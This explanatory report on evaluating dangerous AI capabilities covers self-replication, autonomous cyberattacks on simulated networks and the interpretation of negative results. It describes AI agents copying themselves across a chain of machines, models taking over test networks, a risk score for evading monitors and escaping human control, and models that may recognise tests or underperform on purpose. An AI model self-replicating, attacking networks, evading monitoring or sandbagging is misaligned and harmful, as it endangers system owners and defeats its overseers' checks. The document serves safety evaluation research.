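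Agents that take over a server don't have to pay for it, so they avoid the identity check that every model failed in RepliBench. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In one demonstration, a Qwen model spread through a chain of four machines in under three hours, and each copy attacked the next machine without human help.

This was an end-to-end test of a simplified task. The servers had one easy flaw each and no defences, the researchers told the agents where to find them, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. Only servers with powerful graphics processors could run the models. The test left out much of what RepliBench calls persistence, and it did not include extracting weights from a secure company. It is strong evidence that models can combine the steps it included, but whether they can also complete the remaining steps must still be inferred.

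### Testing the bottlenecks of an attack

Misuse is another reason to test component skills, because a human attacker can carry out the steps the model can't. A model that could never complete the activity alone might still be dangerous if it helps with one step, though the danger depends heavily on which step.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, built a method for Google DeepMind around this idea. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, from more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They divided each attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's aim. They then used records of past attacks and expert estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise from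 attackers.

Suppose a team needs 100 days to carry out an attack, with 70 spent finding a usable flaw and 30 on everything else. A model that halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 35 days, while one that halves the time for all the other stages saves only 15, even though it helps with more stages. If a model eliminated the 70 days, the team would still need 30, and some other stage would become the bottleneck.

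Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. An outside company, Pattern Labs, had written the challenges and kept them private, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Some required several skills in a small simulated network. The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at challenges about avoiding detection and identification, 30% of those about developing malware, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, though it might make them faster and let them work on a larger scale.

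This method can work even if the model can't link the steps, since people can do that, but it depends on the researchers having found the right bottlenecks. They identified these by studying attacks that humans planned, and a stage that is hard for humans may be easy for an AI system, or the reverse. Attackers with a capable model might also choose a different kind of attack that people had avoided because it took too much labour.

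The researchers also had to infer how much time and other resources Gemini would save an attacker from the number of challenges it solved. Gemini could use at most 30 commands per challenge, and a challenge counted as solved only if Gemini found the hidden text. A model that completed most of a challenge and then got stuck would score nothing, although it might have saved a human attacker several days. The framework proposes measuring the resources directly, such as by comparing how long a task takes with and without the model, which would fit the argument better than solve rates.

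Google DeepMind has continued to use this approach with newer models. *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's key skills benchmark, but none of the 13 challenges in the second version from start to finish. The company decided that the model had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. The second result is good evidence that the model couldn't complete those 13 challenges alone under the test conditions. It is weaker evidence about how much the model would help a skilled attacker, for the same reason as with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Tests in which agents attack a whole simulated network give more direct evidence about what models can do alone.

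### Can an average represent a chain?

Reports often combine component results into one number, usually by averaging them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for self-replication, as part of a larger score for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. It divides self-replication into subtasks, including finding the model's files, copying them to another computer and starting the copy. It then combines the success rates and treats the result as an estimate of the model's ability to replicate itself.

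They then average this estimate with a score for software engineering to get a score for autonomy. A model that couldn't replicate at all but solved 80% of the software problems would get 40% for autonomy. Next, they average autonomy with scores for cyberattacks and for weapons-related knowledge to get an overall score for harmful capability, C. The last step is a multiplication:

risk score = M × C × E

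Here M is the model's tendency to pursue harmful goals and E is its ability to evade monitoring. Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because they think humans lose control only if all three are present. That is a good reason, and it applies equally to the subtasks of replication, since a model that can't copy its files won't produce a working copy, however good it is at finding them.

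If the replication estimate is an average, like the scores above it, it can be badly wrong. Suppose replication requires six subtasks. A model that always succeeds at five and always fails the sixth averages 83% but can't replicate. A model that succeeds at each subtask 83% of the time has the same average and, if the subtasks are independent, a 33% chance of replicating.

Averages can also make a model look safer than it is. If three of the subtasks are alternative ways to start a copy, a model that always succeeds at one and never at the others will average 33% across them, but its success rate at starting a copy is 100% because it needs only one method.

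An average may still be useful for comparing models. Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent could do something harmful and try to hide it from a monitor. The correlation between a model's risk score and how often it did so was 0.84. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.54 to 0.95 by the usual approximation, and five of the models are from the Qwen family. The correlation is also for the overall risk score, so it doesn't show that the replication estimate predicts replication.

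In the Claude Opus results, the average success rate per step also ranked the three models correctly. But it rose by only 11 points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while success at the whole task rose from 16% to 81%. A developer watching the average would have seen steady progress and could have missed the point at which the model became reliable. The success rate on the weakest step would have been a much better warning, because it rose from 23% to 85%.

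## What happened when AI agents were given whole attacks instead of separate tasks?

Cybersecurity testers can build a harmless imitation of a company's network and let a model attack the whole of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which designed RepliBench, has tested models on both separate hacking tasks and complete simulated attacks. Comparing the results shows how well success at separate tasks predicts success at a whole attack.

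### From hidden flags to simulated networks

AISI's separate tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to retrieve hidden text from a small, self-contained system. They cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking ciphers and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which typically requires ten or more years of experience. It used 70 of its 96 tasks for the comparisons in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and only eight of those were expert level.

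AISI notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation. A real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines and may take human experts days or weeks. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry an attack from one machine to the next.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with about 20 machines. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The designers planted a route of weaknesses for the attacker to find. Another range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both ranges the model starts with access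 to the network, so neither tests the initial break-in.

### Results on the first two ranges

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

That six-step lead came mostly from the three successful runs, which account for 96 of roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. The important change was that Mythos Preview sometimes completed the whole attack, which the average doesn't show well.

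Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that an attacker has to cross before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Anyone who relied on the earlier failure at Cooling Tower would have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which had the same model name.

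By July, an open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had also completed The Last Ones. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. That average was only one step above that of Opus 4.6, which never finished. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable succeeded six and seven times out of ten. Kimi K3's one success matters more because anyone can download the model and keep trying.

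### What ten attempts cannot show

Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. For six in ten, it runs from about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that the newer checkpoint's better result on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is further evidence of a real improvement.

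A score of zero is uncertain too. A model that completes the range 20% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 11% of such tests:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

More runs on The Last Ones would narrow these intervals, but they wouldn't test a model on any other company's network. AISI had only two ranges at that point, and it treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of separate tasks.

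*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges that other researchers published in June, found that leading AI systems could complete a meaningful share of realistic attack tasks. But their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in. This makes it less likely that the uneven results on The Last Ones came from a peculiarity of its design.

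### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a harder range on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave them no further guidance.

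When testers plant an attack route in a range, they know an attacker can complete the range, and they have a list of steps to count. Zero Energy had no planted route, so if every model had failed, AISI would have had trouble telling whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more compute or different prompts might have changed the result.

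GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Passing a test is a different task from building one, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out about some news coverage that contrasted the fastest run with the five months AISI had spent building the range. A better sign of the pace is that the models beat the range the first time AISI used it, when AISI had expected that to take much longer.

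However, AISI had made a mistake in setting up the range. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the models could reach protected internal systems from the start, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. They had no login details, but they began much like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

The 23 successes are therefore strong evidence that these models can take control of this network once they have a foothold in it, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. Nobody can tell from these runs how many would have succeeded without the error. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

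### Could anyone have predicted this from separate tasks?

Mythos Preview had a larger lead on separate tasks when they were expert-level. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it scored about 95% on non-expert tasks and 85% on apprentice tasks, similar to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. On expert tasks, AISI's April figure for it was 73%. In a later comparison reported by the news site gentic.news, it scored 68.6% on expert tasks, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

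Two other pairs of models had closer scores on separate tasks but still got different results on a range. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on separate tasks at all four levels of difficulty. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports high scores for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own separate challenges.

| Models compared | Separate tasks | Whole attack |
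|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 | 68.6% and 52.4% on expert tasks | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 and 0 of 10 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | About equal at all four levels | The Last Ones: 16 steps and 11 steps on average |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% and 94% on simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws | Zero Energy: every completed attempt and none |

Sol looked slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's scores for the separate challenges, but on Zero Energy, one model always succeeded and the other always failed.

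Multiplying the scores doesn't give a reliable forecast either. If Mythos Preview did as well on each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones as it does on non-expert tasks, it would complete the range about 19% of the time. If it did only as well as it does on expert tasks, it would succeed less than once in 20,000 attempts. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

A model could fail a component test completely and still carry out a whole attack. AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and tested how far it could get in exploiting each one. It never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, whereas the leading models reached it for 20 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once. That range evidently didn't require the skill Kimi K3 lacked, so the failed test would have been poor support for an argument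 that the model was unable to attack weakly defended networks.

The ability to link steps together may not explain all these differences, although Irregular says in *CyScenarioBench* that models often perform well on individual tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or to fix errors they caused themselves. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk, but these failures would make such tests overestimate what a model can do alone.

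Another explanation is that the separate tasks were close to saturation. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Zero Energy may also have included one problem that Sol couldn't solve under any conditions. AISI acknowledges that a record of completed steps doesn't show whether a model stopped because one step was too hard or because it couldn't keep a long attack going.

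Testers could distinguish these explanations by restarting a model at the step where it got stuck and giving it everything it needs from the earlier steps. If it then succeeds, it was capable of that step, and the problem arose in the steps leading up to it.

### From a simulated network to a real one

After the April results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access. Each qualification matches a feature of The Last Ones. The claim still generalizes from the one network AISI had tested to a whole class, but not to conditions that differ in any obvious way from the test. AISI said it couldn't be sure about well-defended systems. Zero Energy has since provided evidence about a better-defended network, although with newer models from another company.

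AISI says the results support OpenAI's judgement that the Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The models received only a general goal, as the threshold requires. AISI also reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The accidental foothold makes it less clear that the attack was "end-to-end", as the threshold also requires.

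Evaluators also disagree about what counts as "hardened". Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and the same model beat it every time. Both findings can be true, because Zero Energy lacked some protections that a real company might have. AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features for technical reasons, and its machines didn't have the latest security updates.

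The most important omission was a security team to notice an attack and respond, although Zero Energy did have automated protection on its machines. Some evidence suggests that a team would matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC considered AI models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect, and *AgentCyberRange* found that models left warning signs when they faced defences. Among Irregular's challenges, GPT-6 Astra also improved least over Sol on those that tested evading detection, scoring 52% compared with Sol's 51%.

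But a model that sets off alarms on a range may still be able to avoid them. The Last Ones, for example, had no penalty for setting off alarms, so models had no incentive to avoid them. Even when defenders notice an attack, they still have to stop it in time.

Other differences could make a real attack harder or easier. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. A larger network gives an attacker more to search, but also more weaknesses to find. The models also only had to gain control of certain systems, not keep that control, steal data unnoticed or cause damage. AISI describes its results as "a floor" because a human attacker could guide the model when it got stuck, and AISI did not measure how much better the two would do together.

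All of these results also come from models without the cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. They are evidence of what the models can do, and of what could happen if someone stole the weights or got around the safeguards, but they don't show how often an ordinary user could get the same help. The research group Epoch AI reports a related argument from sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cybersecurity benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a range result as a forecast of disaster. It is much weaker evidence about capability, because harm also depends on safeguards, defenders and whether anyone capable of directing such an attack chooses to.

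A developer can act before settling all of this, since successes like Astra's are enough to justify strong safeguards. Decisions are harder when a model fails on a range. For instance, a bank can infer very little from Sol's failures about whether an attacker with Sol, a larger budget and some expertise could get through its network.

More realistic ranges would help. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that this makes tests much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model's failure against an excellent security team is little evidence that a hospital with one overworked administrator would be safe.

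## How can a negative result come from the test and not from the model?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI noted that more time, more computing power or different prompts might have changed the result. When testers fail to bring out an ability that a model has, which researchers call under-elicitation, the low score reflects how the testers ran the test.

A negative result may come from a small computing budget, poor tools, a bad prompt, a formatting error, a refusal or a broken task. Most of these leave signs in the transcript, a log of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results it received.

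| Cause of the low score | What an evaluator may notice | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Small computing budget | Attempts reach the limit while still making progress | Raise the limit on some failed tasks and see whether success rises |
| Poor tools | Repeated tool errors, or commands that call missing programs | Supply the missing tool, or run the model in different software |
| Bad prompt | The model asks for instructions or stops using its tools | Reword the prompt and run the task again |
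| Formatting error | A correct answer in a form the marking software rejects | Have a person read the failed answers |
| Refusal | Apologies, policy warnings or no real attempt | Search the transcripts, then test a version without safety training |
| Broken task | No model succeeds, or stronger models do worse than weaker ones | Have an expert solve the task in the same environment |

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe two more ways a test's design can produce a negative result. Testers often cut off internet access for safety, although real attackers have it. Pass-or-fail marking gives zero to a model that completes 90% of a process but fails at the last step.

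### What the transcripts showed

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports AISI's analysis of 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly sent variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", often through the tool for submitting answers. The marking software counted these refusals as failures, but AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to solve those tasks.

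Other models started work and then gave up, declaring the task impossible, asking for help or telling the user what to do next. The instructions required a tool call on every turn, but AISI found that two agents made one on fewer than half of their turns. AISI thought different prompts might raise these rates but hadn't tested this.

Faulty tasks can lower every model's score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers. They searched for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively badly. After checking by hand, they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and reference answers that broke the airline's own policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts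 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing tasks that agents fail raises the average even if the tasks are sound, so this correction depends on the accuracy of the manual check.

Poor tools and marking errors can both lower a model's score on the same test. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its creators reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their own scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that, within about a week, an outside researcher ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it scored 78%. Some of the remaining failures were correct answers that the marking software rejected over tiny rounding differences. After the creators corrected the marking and removed an impossible task, the score was 95%.

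The better scaffold for one model may be worse for another. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the creators' scaffold and 42% with Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared two scaffolds on that programming benchmark. The smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 37.4% with one and 52.1% with the other, while the largest gained only about four points. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the model developers' specialised tools didn't outperform METR's own scaffolds for the two models it tested. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a popular tool gives the best result, but when a model fails, trying a second scaffold is a useful check.

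Kapoor and colleagues point out that testers can fix refusals and infrastructure faults by hand in a small test, but not across hundreds of tasks. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* uses language models and text searches to find refusals and misconfigured environments in large collections of transcripts.

### What happened when testers raised the computing budget

Evaluators usually limit how much computing a model can use by capping its tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. In its transcript study, AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. In March 2026, it published tests with Irregular that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on AISI's hacking tasks and 1,000 turns on Irregular's.

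AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10, which many attackers could afford. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators must repeat many tasks several times.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so over the range AISI tested:

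S(B) ≈ a + b log₂ B

Here B is the budget, S(B) is the success rate with that budget, and a and b depend on the model and the tasks. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would require raising the budget to 100 million tokens. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100% and models may stop improving well before that.

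McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to other subjects. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results from 71 hacking tasks and The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models.

In the new tests, each model had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The software summarised earlier parts of a long attempt so that the model could continue beyond its context limit. Models could submit more than one answer, and in half of the attempts the software showed whether each answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, its score. The researchers tracked how success changed as the models used more tokens.

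The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level evaluators typically use, or above the highest typical level where budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
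| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest averages are uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their typical budgets are large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

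On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they weren't. Whether evaluators should give this feedback depends on whether it would be available in the real activity. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, but someone asking an open scientific question often has no quick way to check the answer.

### Why newer models gained more

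Until late 2025, giving models more compute rarely helped much on hacking tasks. Models lost track of what they had done, struggled to recover from mistakes and planned long tasks badly, so more compute mostly led to more unproductive work. Newer models used the extra compute better.

McFadyen and colleagues separated this improvement into three parts on six of the benchmarks. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six. On all but HealthBench, they also succeeded in more of their attempts at tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. The gains at large budgets therefore came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently.

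A test with a small token budget can miss much of this progress. AISI measured it with the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

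The pattern has exceptions. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the largest useful computing budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

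### Why the medical benchmark reached a plateau

On HealthBench Hard, all six models stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Here the models had no tools and could only write answers to medical questions, and rereading an answer may not help a model that doesn't know a relevant fact.

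McFadyen and colleagues also consider explanations unrelated to the models' medical ability. The scaffold may have suited the task badly, or GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers, may have failed to detect improvements.

The models also left most of the budget unused. The software stopped an attempt once a model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row, and nearly all HealthBench attempts ended that way. When the researchers compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, with success defined as scoring above a cut-off set at the median. The plateau is therefore good evidence that these models gained little from continuing a single attempt, but not that they had reached their best possible performance.

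Like RepliBench's pass@10 scores, the 78% figure is the share of questions solved in at least one of ten attempts. A hospital would need someone to choose the best of the ten answers.

### Why AISI wants a curve

AISI wants evaluators to report how success changes with the computing budget, instead of a single score. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more compute. A plateau is better evidence of a limit, although a different scaffold might still raise the score.

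McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a curve is rising at the end of a test with this formula:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate in percent, the cap is the largest token budget, and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counts as weak if g is below one. For example, if a model succeeds 30% of the time with 25 million tokens and 32% with 50 million, g is about 6.6, so the test has probably stopped too early. On AISI's hacking tasks, g was still above one for all ten models at the 50-million-token cap.

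A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may include the complex attacks that most concern evaluators. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

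A reader can also use the curve to consider different attackers. Its lower end shows what someone with little money might achieve, while its upper end is relevant to a government or a wealthy criminal group. As tokens become cheaper, more people can afford results that once required a large budget.

Very large computing budgets are too expensive to use in every test. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point beyond which more computing doesn't help a model complete harder tasks. It also hopes to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but a forecast would be another inference that evaluators have to check.

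### What fine-tuning adds

Giving a model more compute won't help if it refuses the task or misunderstands what the testers want. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, which Clymer and colleagues recommend for inability arguments, can remove some of these obstacles. If the model still fails new tasks of the same kind, a refusal or an unfamiliar format is a less likely explanation. The training tasks should be similar but not identical to the test tasks, or the model could memorise the answers.

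Fine-tuning can fail too. Goemans and colleagues warn that the model may not learn to apply the demonstrations to new cases. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies when fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting doesn't. According to the paper, fine-tuning also doesn't help testers estimate what a model would gain from new tools, a better scaffold or a very large training run that teaches it new abilities.

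A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately perform below its ability. Either possibility weakens a negative result, and repeating the test may not help because the same cause could lower every score. Goemans and colleagues consider fine-tuning useful evidence against deliberate underperformance, but not proof.

### Why users may find better methods after release

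Evaluators who try to match a motivated attacker's effort have no clear stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. If someone discovers a better technique after a wide release, the developer may turn out to have released the model without sufficient safeguards.

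Users have several advantages over evaluators. Evaluators must divide limited time among many tasks, whereas a determined user can spend months on one. There are also many more users, and only one of them has to find a method that works. They can share methods and use tools that didn't exist at the time of the test. The outside researcher who nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench did so soon after the benchmark's creators published their result, even though the creators had been trying to measure the model fairly.

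Testing versions of the model without safeguards offsets some of these advantages. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls on companies to publish results both with and without safeguards.

### What a report of a negative result should state

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines the quantity that a test measures as:

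A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)

A is the expected success rate of model M when it follows procedure π on a set of tasks (D), given the information available to it (I), the environment in which it works (E), the software that runs it (H) and the computing budget (B). A score estimates A under those conditions, so a reader needs to know them to judge what a failure means.

Published reports often leave out the budgets and scaffolds used in testing. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, says that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models don't disclose enough about budgets and scaffolds for others to reproduce the scores. It also notes that OpenAI counts a hacking task as solved on the basis of 12 attempts. Allowing many attempts makes a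 negative result more convincing, but readers still need to know how much the model could do in each one.

A report of a negative result should state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and whether its safeguards were active
- what the tasks required, and whether a person or another model had solved them in the same environment
- the prompts, tools, scaffold and internet access that the model had
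- the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts, and whether success was still rising at the limit
- how many failures involved refusals, tool faults or marking errors, and who checked the transcripts
- whether the evaluators fine-tuned the model on similar tasks, and how it then performed
- which users the evaluators had in mind, and how much skill, time and money they assumed those users would have

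Some of these details could help an attacker, so a developer may need to give them to an independent reviewer instead of publishing them.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved none of 40 hacking tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that the model can't solve those tasks if an expert had solved all 40 in the same environment, the model made genuine attempts, and neither fine-tuning nor a tenfold increase in budget produced a success. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the model couldn't solve the tasks or refused to try.

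## How much does a run of tests with no failures prove?

The number of tests limits what a developer can conclude from a reassuring result, even when refusals, faulty tools and small budgets can't explain it. This applies to tests of both capability and propensity. In the calculations below, a failure is an outcome that testers hope not to see, and a clean run is one with no failures. For example, a chatbot fails if it complies with a dangerous request, and a model fails if it solves a hacking task that the developer hoped it couldn't.

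### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, a clean run of 300 trials has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates make it even less likely. To find an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

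(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials with no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For a model that solves none of 40 hacking tasks, the bound on its success rate is about 7%, so it might still solve one similar task in 14.

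For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the calculation, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.6/n, where n is the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% then takes about 4,600 trials with no failures.

The more familiar margin of error is useless here because it is calculated from the observed failure rate. With no failures, it is zero, even after three trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using margins of this kind for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

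The probability that the failure rate is below the 95% bound depends partly on what the developer had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean run should shift that belief. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it does little to distinguish those two rates.

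### From thousands of tests to millions of uses

Some behaviours are too rare for testing to reveal but common enough to occur regularly after release. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses, the chance that 10,000 tests will miss it is:

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses on average, and its developer runs 10,000 tests. The developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet should expect ten in a million uses. The true rate could also be much higher. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests with no failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses.

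The table uses Kaur's figures for test sizes. The 520 tests correspond to AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests show no failures | Chance that 10,000 tests show none | Expected failures in a million uses | Clean tests needed for a 95% bound at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0 | 10,000 | 299 |
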